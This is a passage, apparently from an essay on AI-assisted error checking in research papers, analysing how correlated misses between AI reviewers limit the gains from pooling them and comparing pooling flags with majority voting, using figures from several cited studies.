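| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 70% | 2.17 |
| Two, misses independent (r = 0) | 91% | 2.64 |
| Two, r = 0.27 | 85% | 2.35 |
| Two, r = 0.54 | 80% | 2.13 |
| Two, identical misses (r = 1) | 70% | 1.82 |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.54, the second reviewer finds another 10% of the errors but adds so many false alarms that the pair is no better than one reviewer at telling wrong passages from correct ones. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds only false alarms.

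The two middle correlations come from Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test. The highest, 0.54, was between a commonly available AI reviewer from Stanford and the pooled results of three models given the one-sentence prompt. Skepthical and Claude Code had a correlation of 0.27. From their hit rates of 71% and 61%, I estimate that together they would have caught about 83% of the errors, compared with 89% if their misses had been independent. For citation and numerical errors, their correlation was only about 0.04. Skepthical was best at finding citation errors because it read the cited papers, and Claude Code was best at finding numerical errors because it wrote programs to check the numbers. These different methods seem to have made the two tools more useful together.

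Litvak's results show how misleading it can be to assume that systems miss errors independently. Under that assumption, multiplying the eleven systems' miss rates would leave about 0.015 of the 100 errors uncaught, but seven went uncaught. Some of the eleven were the same model with different settings, so considerable overlap was likely. Running the same model three times didn't uncover any further errors.

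Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs of comments compared, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper and probably led them all to pick the most prominent problems. Human reviewers had no such limit and averaged almost nine. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks more useful than adding a third AI reviewer to two others.

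For errors that don't look strange, it is better for an editor to collect every reviewer's flags and check each one against the source than to take a majority vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. Voting is good at removing false alarms, but it also discards errors that only one reviewer noticed. If three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of catching a subtle error, at least one will catch it 66% of the time, but a majority will do so only 22% of the time.

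Pooling can't catch an error that every reviewer misses for the same reason. None of Litvak's eleven systems caught the missing statement about unreported measures, and a twelfth reading of the same kind would probably have missed it too. A checklist item on whether the authors disclosed all their measures would direct even a tired reviewer to the gap.
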